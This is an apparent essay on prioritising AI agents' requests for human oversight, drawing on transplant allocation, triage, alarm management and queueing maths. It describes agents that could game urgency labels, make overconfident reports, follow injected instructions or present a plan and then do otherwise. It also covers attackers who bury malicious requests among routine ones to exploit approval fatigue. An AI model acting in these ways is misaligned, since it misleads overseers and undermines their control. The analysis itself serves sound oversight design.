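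The evidence on exceptions is similarly mixed. Narang, Cascino and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes*, found that exceptions at the top level grew from 2.3% to 9.8% of listings between 2018 and 2024. Patients with these exceptions got hearts about as fast as others at that level but had a 31% lower risk of leaving the list because they died or deteriorated. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* nevertheless concludes that exceptions put patients at roughly the right levels, because exception patients at the top two levels still died at much higher rates than those at the levels below. Doctors seem to have overstated these patients' urgency by less than a whole level.

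By 2022 the death rate among pump patients had moved closer to that of status 3 patients, so the committee changed the rule. Since September 2025, a centre that wants status 2 for a patient on a pump generally has to show that the patient had low blood pressure and other measured signs of a failing heart, and that heart drugs at set doses failed first. Carmack and Messick estimate that 65% to 83% of 2,206 earlier registrations for pump patients would not have met this standard, although some centres may have tried the drugs without recording it. The rule now also covers a second type of device, to keep centres from switching to it to get status 2.

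Asking for proof can hurt patients who truly need the pump, because they may first have to go through a treatment that fails. During the consultation, commenters pointed out that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms, so OPTN added an exemption for patients who develop them.

### Why a waiting room is harder to game

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, describes in general terms what happened with hearts. A decision-maker announces a rule, and the people it affects then change whatever the rule is based on, as long as the result is worth it to them. The decision-maker should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have adapted to it, even if another rule fits past data better. Parker and colleagues' expected figures came from patients treated under the old rules, and doctors then changed their treatments.

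Suppose overseers give priority to any request that scores 70 or more, requesters will spend up to 20 minutes to get priority, and exaggerating a score by one point takes a minute. Every requester with a true score between 50 and 70 will then report 70. The company could raise the threshold to 90, so that exaggerating is worthwhile only for requests with a true score of at least 70. The right requests would then get priority, but their senders would each spend up to 20 minutes exaggerating, and an honest requester who reports a true 80 would wait with the rest. The drug trial places the same kind of burden on heart patients.

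The method depends on how hard the score is to change. The company can use the obvious threshold if nobody can change the score, but no threshold works if anyone can raise it without effort or penalty, as with the "urgent" label.

Patients in an emergency department can do little to fake their vital signs, because the triage nurse measures pulse and oxygen level herself and a patient can't easily lower his own oxygen. She also has no particular interest in getting one patient seen before another, whereas a transplant doctor favors his own patient.

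Patients also have little chance to learn which words get them seen sooner, because most visit an emergency department rarely. A transplant centre lists patients every month and knows the rules very well. An agent resembles the transplant centre more than the patient, because one model may send thousands of requests under the same rule. If training rewards getting quick answers, the model can drift towards whatever wording gets them.

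### What models report about themselves

Even an agent with nothing to gain may misstate its uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. The paper suggests deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. An agent whose developer rewards only finished tasks has the same reason to guess instead of asking for help.

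Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested self-knowledge more directly in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task and then had them try it. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

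This suggests that an overseer could use an agent's reports to compare that agent's requests with each other, even if its estimates of success are too high. If the tasks that a model rates at 90% succeed 60% of the time, the overseer can read 90% as 60%. The growing overconfidence on long tasks is harder to correct for, and it appears when the agent has the most unfinished work that it could damage.

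Newer models may do better. The experiments also measured confidence in success, not urgency. A model could accurately predict whether its deletion command will run and still be poor at estimating how much losing the data would harm the company.

### When the distortion comes from outside text

Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and some of that text may be meant to mislead them. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in this material so that an agent follows them instead of its user's. An outsider could then distort the ranking of requests by influencing what the agent asks, how urgent it says the request is, or whether it asks at all.

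Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this and published the results in its announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, for example by leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded. With Codex's review switched off, 19.03% succeeded.

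The result for Codex shows that outside text could still steer at least one widely used agent, even with an automatic reviewer in place. The comparison between the companies deserves more caution, because Anthropic paid for the test and its product did better. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios in advance, though, and both products used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built. But that connection left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation.

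Some risk could also remain despite zero successes. Ten runs of one scenario are much alike, so it is safer to count 72 separate tests than 720. If 4% of all such scenarios could defeat the product, a random sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

The test also didn't measure urgency labels. Its attacks had to make an agent do something plainly harmful, which a reviewer can recognise. But a supplier's email can exaggerate an invoice's urgency without giving any instruction, and an agent that repeats the claim hasn't disobeyed anyone.

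### How many labels to audit

A company can remove the benefit of false "urgent" labels by auditing some urgent requests. Suppose a false label gets an ordinary request answered 20 minutes sooner, and a team caught using one loses priority for long enough to add 100 minutes to its waiting time. If auditors check a share *p* of urgent requests and always recognise a false label, each false label saves the team 20 minutes but adds an average of 100*p* minutes of waiting. The team stops gaining time when 100*p* is at least 20, so auditors have to check at least one urgent request in five.

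The share of labels auditors need to check depends on when they check them. If they check before anyone answers, a team they catch also loses the 20 minutes, so checking one label in six is enough to deter false ones. If they check afterwards and recognise only half of the false labels, they have to check two in five. Missing that many is a realistic worry, because a refused request leaves little evidence of how urgent it was.

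With 50 urgent requests a day and ten minutes per audit, checking one in five takes 100 minutes of skilled time daily. If the company raised the penalty to 400 minutes, it could check just one in twenty instead. But if it raised the penalty and still checked one in five, it would deter some honest requesters from using the urgent label. An agent that is 60% sure its request is urgent would face an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.4 × 400 = 32 minutes for using a label that saves 20 minutes, so it would do better to leave the label off even though the request is probably urgent.

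These calculations assume that the penalty matters to whoever chose the label. A hospital's managers will still remember a fine a year later. An agent's session may be over before anyone audits its request, and the next session starts from the same model with no memory of the penalty. The company can also start a hundred copies at once. Making an agent wait 100 minutes delays its user, but there is no reason to think it deters the agent.

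So the penalty has to fall on someone who is still around. Penalising the user's team gives it a reason to stop asking for false urgency labels and to limit what its agents read, even when a stranger's text caused the false label. The developer can go further by penalising false labels in training, which changes every later copy of the model at once. No fine affects all hospitals so directly. But training can penalise only the false labels that graders recognise, and it may end up favouring those they miss.

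### Measurements, allowances and track records

The liver reform suggests relying less on what requesters say. Software can check many facts about a request, such as whether a backup exists and how many records a command would delete. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now does some of this without depending on the agent's description. It sees the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, and it checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there.

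Measurement also helps with agents that don't ask. If the software requires approval for every deletion on a live system, the request reaches the queue whether or not the agent thought it necessary, much as a nurse takes a pulse without waiting for a complaint. But as with the heart rules, a measured fact can still mislead if the requester can change it. Measurement also does little for clarifications, such as whether invoice prices were meant to include tax, because no log shows the answer.

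A company could limit how many requests each team can label urgent. If a team gets five urgent requests a week, it has to decide which of its own requests matter most, and it usually knows that better than the overseer does. Snyder's results give this some support, since competing centres exaggerated but still seem to have put their own sickest patients first. The limit has to apply to the whole team, not to each agent, because otherwise a team could get more urgent requests by starting more agents.

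Equal allowances work poorly when teams' needs differ. If each team gets five urgent labels a week, a team with twelve urgent requests runs out with seven still to send, while a team with one has four labels left over for trivial questions. The first team should be able to exceed its limit if it accepts an audit of every extra label. An allowance should limit only how often a team can claim priority, not whether an agent may ask for help, because otherwise agents will guess when the labels run out.

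Track records adjust to such differences automatically. If auditors found that 30 of a team's last 50 urgent labels were justified, the overseer can treat its next one as 60% likely to be urgent. With 50 audits, the true share could plausibly be from about 45% to 72%, so small teams will have very rough scores for a long time. Pooling requests from every team that uses the same model would give a more precise estimate of how often that model's urgent labels are justified, and no hospital could collect that much evidence about a single patient. But the estimate would apply only to that version of the model, which the developer may replace within months.

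## What changes when requests arrive at machine volume and speed?

Even if agents label every request honestly, somebody still has to answer it. Hospitals can staff for the patients they expect, but a company can start a hundred more agents in a minute and can't train overseers that fast.

### Patients, prompts and agents

The hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied averaged between 77 and 356 emergency visits a day. According to Anthropic, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. A single developer at the upper end therefore gets about as many requests as a large emergency department gets patients.

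But most prompts concern something trivial compared with a patient's condition, such as running a test. A triage nurse spends two to four minutes on each arrival, while a developer who gets 300 prompts in an eight-hour day is interrupted in her own work every 96 seconds on average.

The largest published numbers, which Anthropic released in September 2026 about the agents it uses itself, need even more careful reading. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A running agent hasn't necessarily asked anyone anything, so we can't compare 30,000 agents with 356 patients. A monitor screens every action before it runs, and analysed more than a billion decisions that month. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, also reports that the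 monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them to people.

| What is counted | Approximate number a day |
|---|---|
| patients at the quietest hospital | 77 |
| patients at the busiest hospital | 356 |
| permission decisions for one developer | dozens or hundreds |
| agent decisions that Anthropic's monitor screened | 32 million |
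| agent decisions that the monitor blocked | 690 |
| transcripts that software flagged for another automated check | 14,000 |
| flagged cases that reached a person | 7 |

Seven cases a day is a light load, but these are reviews after the event and don't include the ordinary questions that agents send to the employees who use them. If each of the 30,000 running agents asked one three-minute question a day, answering them would take 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 people working eight hours each.

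Most users are far below this scale. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of Claude Code activity and found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, and only 4.7% reached four or more. The data don't count helper agents that a session starts by itself, so the true number of agents running at once is probably higher, and it is likely to grow. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their total use is rising rapidly.

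### How waiting time grows

Suppose a company has five overseers and each request takes one of them three minutes on average, so together they can answer 100 an hour. If requests arrive at random, the Erlang C formula gives the average wait. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published it in 1917 for telephone exchanges.

Let *λ* be the number of requests an hour, and let *a* be the average number of overseers the work keeps busy, which here is *λ*/20. For five overseers, the formula is:

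*B* = (*a*⁵/5!) × 5/(5 − *a*)

chance of having to wait = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + *a*³/3! + *a*⁴/4! + *B*)

average wait in hours = chance of having to wait / (100 − *λ*)

The first five terms in the denominator are the relative likelihoods that zero, one, two, three or four overseers are busy, and *B* is the relative likelihood that all five are. At 80 requests an hour, *a* is 4 and *B* is 42.7, so the chance of having to wait is 42.7/77.0, or 55%. Dividing that by the spare capacity of 20 requests an hour gives an average wait of 0.028 hours, or 1.7 minutes.

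| Requests an hour | Share of overseers' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 9 seconds |
| 80 | 80% | 1.7 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 10.5 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | 58.5 minutes |
| 105 | 100% | grows without limit |

If overseers can handle 100 requests an hour, an increase from 80 to 95 adds less than a fifth to their work but makes the wait about six times as long. At 105, they fall behind by five requests every hour and end an eight-hour shift about 40 behind. More and more requests then wait longer than the reversibility window, and refusal has to be the default for them.

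Ranking requests by urgency changes who waits, but it doesn't shorten the average wait if all requests take equally long. Suppose a tenth of the requests are urgent and go first. At 95 requests an hour, urgent ones wait about 35 seconds on average and the others 11.6 minutes. At 105 an hour, urgent ones still wait only about 40 seconds, while the backlog of other requests keeps growing. Ranking is therefore most valuable when the queue is overloaded, provided it identifies the urgent requests correctly.

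### One fault, thousands of requests

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Patients mostly arrive this way, because one person's appendicitis has nothing to do with another's. But if a company changes the settings of its login service, every agent that uses the service may hit the same error and ask the same question within seconds.

Suppose requests still average 80 an hour but now arrive in batches of 40 at random times. With the same five overseers, the average wait rises from 1.7 minutes to about 59. A company that planned its staffing from hourly averages would badly underestimate the wait.

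Hospitals also get batches of patients, for example after a coach crash or during a flu epidemic, so this is a difference of degree. They have special procedures for these batches because they are unusual. For a company whose agents all run the same model and use the same tools, batches of requests can be ordinary.

The number of agents also affects the queue, but the effect depends on whether they stop to wait for answers. Suppose each agent works for an hour on average, asks a question, and halts until it gets an answer. The five overseers, who together can answer 100 questions an hour, can then keep up with about 105 agents. If the company runs 200, each agent spends about as long waiting as working, and the extra agents don't increase the total work done. The queue can't grow without limit, because a halted agent asks no more questions.

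If the agents do other work while they wait, they can keep adding questions, and the backlog keeps growing. Hiring more overseers may also not help for long, because the company can respond to faster answers by running more copies of its agents. A hospital that shortens its waits may attract some extra patients, but it can't create more of them at will.

### One answer for a whole batch

Forty identical questions may need only one answer. If software combines each batch in the example into one request, the overseers face two decisions an hour instead of 80. They could spend fifteen minutes on each and use only a tenth of their time.

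A hospital can rarely save work by dealing with many patients' problems at once. Forty passengers from a coach crash need forty examinations, and even people who have eaten the same poison each need a dose of antidote that suits their weight and health. Machine volume makes the overseers' job harder if they read every request separately, but it can make the job easier if the requests have a common cause.

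The danger is that a wrong answer also applies to the whole batch. Suppose an overseer answers 5% of requests wrongly. If she handles 2,000 deletions separately, she makes about 100 mistakes. If she settles them all with one answer, there is a 5% chance that she makes 2,000 mistakes at once. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a company can often recover from losing 100 files and may not recover from losing all 2,000. The mass process kill that Anthropic's reviewer stopped would have hit about two thousand pods, so a few careless approvals could have been enough to cause damage on that scale. A company can limit this risk by applying the answer to a few cases first and checking the results before applying it to the rest.

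The requests also have to be alike in the ways that matter. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 deletions concern files that somebody still needs. If the overseer opens 20 requests at random, she has only an 18% chance of finding at least one of those deletions. The software should therefore group requests by facts it can check, such as file type and date of last use, not by how the agents describe them.

### Approval fatigue

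Erlang's formula also treats the handling time as fixed, but people who fall behind tend to hurry. If the five overseers cut their average handling time from three minutes to two and a half, they can handle 105 requests an hour with a wait of less than three minutes. The queue then looks healthy even though they are reading less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this sort of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

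The most direct evidence on how carefully people read permission prompts comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

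The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published numbers also show how often the two agreed:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the reviewer and the tester had both checked each command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. People refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% is rough because it rests on only six refusals, but it suggests that the commands the software is most likely to miss are also hard for people to spot. A person who clicks through the same prompts therefore adds little protection.

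Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop is probably due to fatigue, but careless testers may also have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get through more of them. Fatigue can't fully explain the low refusal rate, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Breaks and shorter shifts might bring the refusal rate back to 17%, which is still very low.

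There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to working developers. Anthropic sells the reviewer that won the comparison. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or the reviewer would have refused. Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

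Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may well read plans more carefully, because plans come up less often and cover the whole task. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another design, and most individual commands are safe, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

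Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A company that requires approval for too many actions may therefore end up with less oversight, because its staff turn the requests off.

AI agents' requests for human help are probably closer to hospital alarms than to triage. Clinicians hear so many warnings that need no action that they start to miss the important ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Prescribing software is especially similar, because a prescription goes ahead when a doctor overrides the warning, just as a command does when a developer approves it. A triage nurse, by contrast, sees people who have come for help, and she doesn't see the same harmless case 97 times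 out of 100.

### When more requests mean less safety

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates what happens if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, such as 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Software scores 125 agent actions for risk, and Turan varies how many of them go to the reviewer.

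| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything | Lowest share that gets through | Share of actions the reviewer sees at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 reviews | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 reviews | 39% | 22% | 72% |

A reviewer pays less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Sending fewer requests lets some dangerous actions run unseen, but it leaves more attention for the rest. An attacker can exploit the decline in attention by burying a malicious request among routine ones.

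No people took part in this simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed decline. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. Suppose instead that a user refuses dangerous requests at the testers' rates, 17% among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. In a session of 100 requests, with five dangerous ones evenly spread, she stops 0.55 of the five on average. If software shows her only the 20 riskiest requests, including four of the five dangerous ones, she stops 0.68. She stops slightly more while reviewing a fifth as many requests, but on average more than four of the five dangerous actions still go ahead.

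### Design that weakens overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents, as companies now design and deploy them, not only tires people but also wears down the abilities they need to do it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare occasion when she has to step in. An engineer who hasn't written a database migration for two years will find it harder to tell whether an agent's migration is safe. She is also usually the person who wants the work done, so she has to pursue her own goal while guarding against the agent's mistakes.

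Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model learns to write confident, simplified requests, which then get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers assumed an agent would follow its plan. An agent can present a sensible plan and then do something else, which weakens the case for relying on plans even though users reject many of them.

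Their paper is a review and an argument, with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence on declining skill comes from people writing with chatbots or from self-reports, and the paper describes the training loop as potential. Anthropic's tester study supports the paper's claim that people barely read permission prompts, but it shows a decline within one session, which is different from a loss of skill over months.

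One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. Another is that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is convincing but limited. The second is harder to assess, since newer agents could also make fewer mistakes that need catching. Mitchell and colleagues answer that failures are unavoidable in systems that must suit many users with conflicting needs.

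Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in deliberate friction. An interface could have the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or ask her at important moments what assumption her approval depends on. Agents could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Another sign, a change in how often people accept the software's suggestions, comes from research on alert fatigue in clinical software. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

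Friction takes time that the overseers may not have. In the earlier example, five overseers handled 80 requests an hour with an average wait of 1.7 minutes. If an extra question adds one minute to every request, they can handle only 75 an hour and the queue grows without limit. If the question appears only on the riskiest tenth of requests, the average wait rises to just over two minutes. So the company has to identify the risky requests first and add the question only to those.

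### Automated first review

The obvious way to identify them is to have software do the first review. In Anthropic's internal system, software checks every action, usually within seconds, which no human team could do for 32 million decisions a day.

The human queue depends heavily on what share of requests software settles. Suppose agents send 1,000 an hour to the same company. If software settles 95% of them, 50 reach the five overseers, who start on each one after an average wait of 9 seconds. If it settles 90%, the overseers get 100 an hour, which is the most they can handle, and the queue grows without limit. The requests that remain are also likely to be harder. If they take six minutes each instead of three, the overseers can handle at most 50 an hour, so the queue grows without limit even when software settles 95%.

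*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates mixed teams of developers and agents. Each agent that writes code or fixes bugs takes some of the developers' time to supervise, but the simulation assumes that agents that review code need no supervision. In the cheapest teams across 432 scenarios, 61% of spending on agents goes to finding bugs. Reviewing agents would lose some of their advantage if developers had to check their work too.

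The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis of Anthropic's automated code reviewer. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site before they reached users. That would be a real improvement, since these bugs had got past any checks in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

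Automated mistakes can spread further than human ones. If ten agents send the same dangerous command and the automated reviewer fails to recognise it, the reviewer may well let all ten through. If ten developers reviewed the commands instead, each would have a separate chance to notice the danger. Anthropic's testers refused 5% of missed commands. At that rate, and assuming the developers' lapses were independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would refuse. That refusal could alert the others, though several of the commands might already have run.

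Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but only for properties that don't require judgement, such as whether a backup exists. Anthropic's reviewer also decides questions that do require judgement, such as whether the user meant the agent to delete the original. The tester study supports Anthropic's approach for plainly dangerous commands, where people did so badly that software could be wrong fairly often and still do better. It offers much less support where the answer depends on what the user wants, because a second model that reads the same conversation may have no more information than the first.

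With automated review, software also does the sorting that a triage nurse does in a clinic. Anthropic's system flags 100,000 transcripts each week, and about 50 of them reach a person. If 500 of the flagged transcripts showed something serious, people would see at most a tenth of those, however carefully they read. The overseers' skill then matters less than how well the software ranks the transcripts.

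Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers in that study saw a single bad prompt in a stream of routine ones, while an overseer who gets three requests a day and expects each to matter may read far more carefully. But she might also be out of practice, as Bainbridge would predict, and the study can't show which effect is stronger.

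Companies can also reduce the number of requests agents make. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if something goes wrong. An agent that can't reach the live database never has to ask permission to delete it, but it also can't do any work that needs that database.

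## What should a ranking of agents' requests use in place of acuity?

People still have to choose an order for the requests that software doesn't settle. Acuity is a poor basis for that order because it describes the case but not what will happen if nobody answers. Control-room engineers, programmers, safety analysts and judges also ration attention, and each group has solved part of the problem.

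### Limits on alarms

Each alarm in a refinery or power station should indicate a problem that an operator needs to act on. Most plants take guidance from EEMUA 191, whose latest edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets. An operator should get about one new alarm every ten minutes on average, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. ISA-18.2 allows at most ten in any ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

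Alarm rates in real plants are far above these targets. EEMUA's rate comes to 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators got 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and routinely ignored them. A developer who answers 300 permission prompts in an eight-hour day gets about six every ten minutes, the same as the average operator in oil and gas, although most prompts need much less work than an alarm.

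Alarm engineers limit the number of alarms before they rank them. They also review whether each alarm should exist. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, a team from several departments checks whether the alarm requires an operator to act and whether other alarms already indicate the same condition. A company could review its agents' permission prompts in the same way and remove those that nobody needs to refuse.

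Such a review helps, but may not help enough. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average rate fell by 26%. Operators had been getting about one alarm a minute, so they still got roughly seven times the recommended number.

The priority labels also drift upwards. The Energy Institute puts the share of high-priority alarms in practice at 35%, but it gives the same figure for four industries, so this is probably a rough estimate. Hills, in a thesis on alarm performance, found high-priority alarms at five to six times the standard's limit. Sensors gain nothing from a high priority, so labels can inflate even when the requester has no reason to exaggerate.

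The numerical targets for alarms shouldn't be copied directly. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* explains that they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. Alarm systems are also designed for plants that keep running while the operator thinks, so the pressure in a tank can keep rising during that time, whereas software can hold an agent's command indefinitely.

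### Severity and priority

Programmers often record severity and priority separately in bug reports. Severity is how much damage the fault does, and priority is how soon someone should fix it. A crash in a feature nobody uses is severe but can wait, while a misspelt company name on the home page does little damage but needs fixing today. This distinction suits agents' requests well. A database deletion is severe, but the request has low priority if the software is holding the command.

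*Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on sorting bug reports, alerts and incidents. The systems it covers rank reports, merge duplicates and send each report to someone who can deal with it. These steps matter because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gets about 300 bug reports a day, and people often pass a report from one developer to another before it reaches the right one. Agents' requests need the same routing. If a question about sales tax goes to an engineer, she can only forward it, and the invoices are held up while it waits in a second queue.

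But having two fields doesn't guarantee that anyone fills in the second one properly. The prioritisation stage in Zhao and colleagues' process consists of predicting severity and classifying the type of issue. Neither task measures how much harm a delay would cause. A ranking of agents' requests that copied this stage would rate the held deletion as urgent, as a triage scale does.

### Probability and exposure

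Failure mode and effects analysis at least accounts for more than severity. The risk rating in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* includes a fault's probability and exposure as well as its severity, where exposure means how much of the system the fault affects and for how long. A moderate fault that blocks hundreds of agents can then outrank a severe one that will almost certainly never happen.

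The published test used only severity, because a single system running on invented documents couldn't supply realistic values for probability and exposure. The researchers ran an AI auditing system 220 times. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the sorting rules sent 243 to people, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those 243 were the same finding, repeated in every run because the test setup mistakenly counted hidden files as missing documents. A person needed to make only one decision about all 220.

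The researchers had also planted an accounting error in 100 of the runs. The monitors' findings in those runs looked the same as in clean ones, because basic faults in the auditing system hid the planted errors. Sorting reduced the reviewers' work, but it couldn't direct them to errors the monitors had missed.

Traditional failure analysis rates how likely people are to detect a fault, but this version rates exposure instead. Detection would be worth keeping for agents' requests, because a mistake does little harm if somebody notices it while it can still be reversed. Neither version includes what happens if nobody replies, so a deletion gets the same score whether the software is holding it until someone replies or will run it in ten minutes.

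### Orders for the meantime

A full trial can take years, so a party can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that usually preserves the existing state of affairs until the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case about naval sonar training, a judge considers whether the party asking for the order is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more hardship, and whether the order is in the public interest.

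An overseer can likewise separate the interim order from the final decision. If a billing job is sending doubtful invoices, she can pause it in half a minute and work out later whether the invoices are right. The balance of hardships is also a useful check, because pausing can do harm, as it would in the half-finished database migration.

The requirement that harm be likely fits agents less well. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008) explains that under *Winter*, a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough. The earlier software update, with its 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, would fail that test, even though an hour's delay might cost almost nothing.

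Akin Gump reads the decision as rejecting an older "sliding scale" test, in which a strong case on one point could make up for a weaker case on another. The older test is closer to what an overseer needs. Brown and Fazio argue that it gave courts more flexibility to preserve the existing state when time was short, irreparable harm was imminent and there was little evidence to review. An overseer works under much the same conditions. But both tests are for deciding what to do about a single case, and neither helps a judge choose which case to open first.

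### What clinical triage still offers

The triage nurse's quick first rating is easy to adapt to agents' requests. An overseer can read a request's default and deadline in seconds and decide whether it needs a pause, a prompt answer or neither.

A few broad levels are also better than a finely graded score. Even with five levels, nurses chose the wrong one in about a third of visits by Sax and colleagues' measure, and there is little reason to expect engineers to do better with a hundred. Agents' requests might need only three:

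| Level | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | delay costs at least $10 a minute, or the action becomes irreversible within 10 minutes |
| 2 | the action becomes irreversible within an hour |
| 3 | everything else |

Triage nurses also reassess patients as they wait, and software can reassess requests every minute. A transfer that will execute in 30 minutes starts at level 2 and should move to level 1 after 20 minutes.

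Finally, hospitals choose which mistake they would rather make. In the study by Sax and colleagues, nurses rated about nine visits too high for every one they rated too low. A company can decide how far to lean toward one mistake by estimating what each costs. Suppose treating an urgent request as routine costs $500, and treating a routine request as urgent costs $10 because it delays other requests. The company should then treat a request as urgent whenever the chance that it is urgent exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. In a crowded queue, the delay might cost $100 instead, which would raise the threshold to 100/600, or about 17%.

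*SARC* requires designers to state such thresholds in advance instead of leaving them to whoever writes the code. It accepts more false alarms for actions that must never happen, and it sets the threshold for escalations by how many the operators can handle.

The Emergency Nurses Association says nurses shouldn't change ratings because the department is busy, and it is right that the facts about a case don't depend on the crowd. A threshold that moves with the queue can be consistent with this. An agent's request should keep the same deadline and the same harm from delay however long the queue is, and only its place in the order should change.

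### What a request should record

To rank a request, the overseer's software needs more than the agent's description of what it wants to do. Plant engineers already record comparable information for each alarm. According to Chemical Processing, this includes the consequence of ignoring the problem, the action expected of the operator and the time available to respond.

For an agent's request, the record might look like this. The example is a billing job that sends five doubtful invoices a minute, each with a 40% chance of being wrong and costing $10 to correct:

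| Field | Entry for the billing job | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| default on silence | keeps sending invoices | the software that runs the job |
| time until irreversible | none, once the mail system sends an invoice | the mail system |
| delay cost | $20 a minute | the billing team, for the chance and cost of an error; the job's log, for the sending rate |
| handling time | 4 minutes | records of similar requests |
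| common cause | none found | software that compares error messages |

The last column matters as much as the others. If the agent supplies its own delay cost, auditors should know to check it. If a team estimated the cost of an error two years ago, somebody should check that the estimate still holds. *SARC* recommends giving every threshold an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history, and these values would benefit from the same records.

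Some fields will be empty, especially at first. The software shouldn't treat an unknown delay cost as zero, because that would send the requests nobody understands to the back of the queue. It could use a high value for that type of request until someone enters a better one. *SARC* is strict about gaps in its own records, and treats a rule that lacks any of its five fields as a comment rather than a constraint.

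### A queue of five

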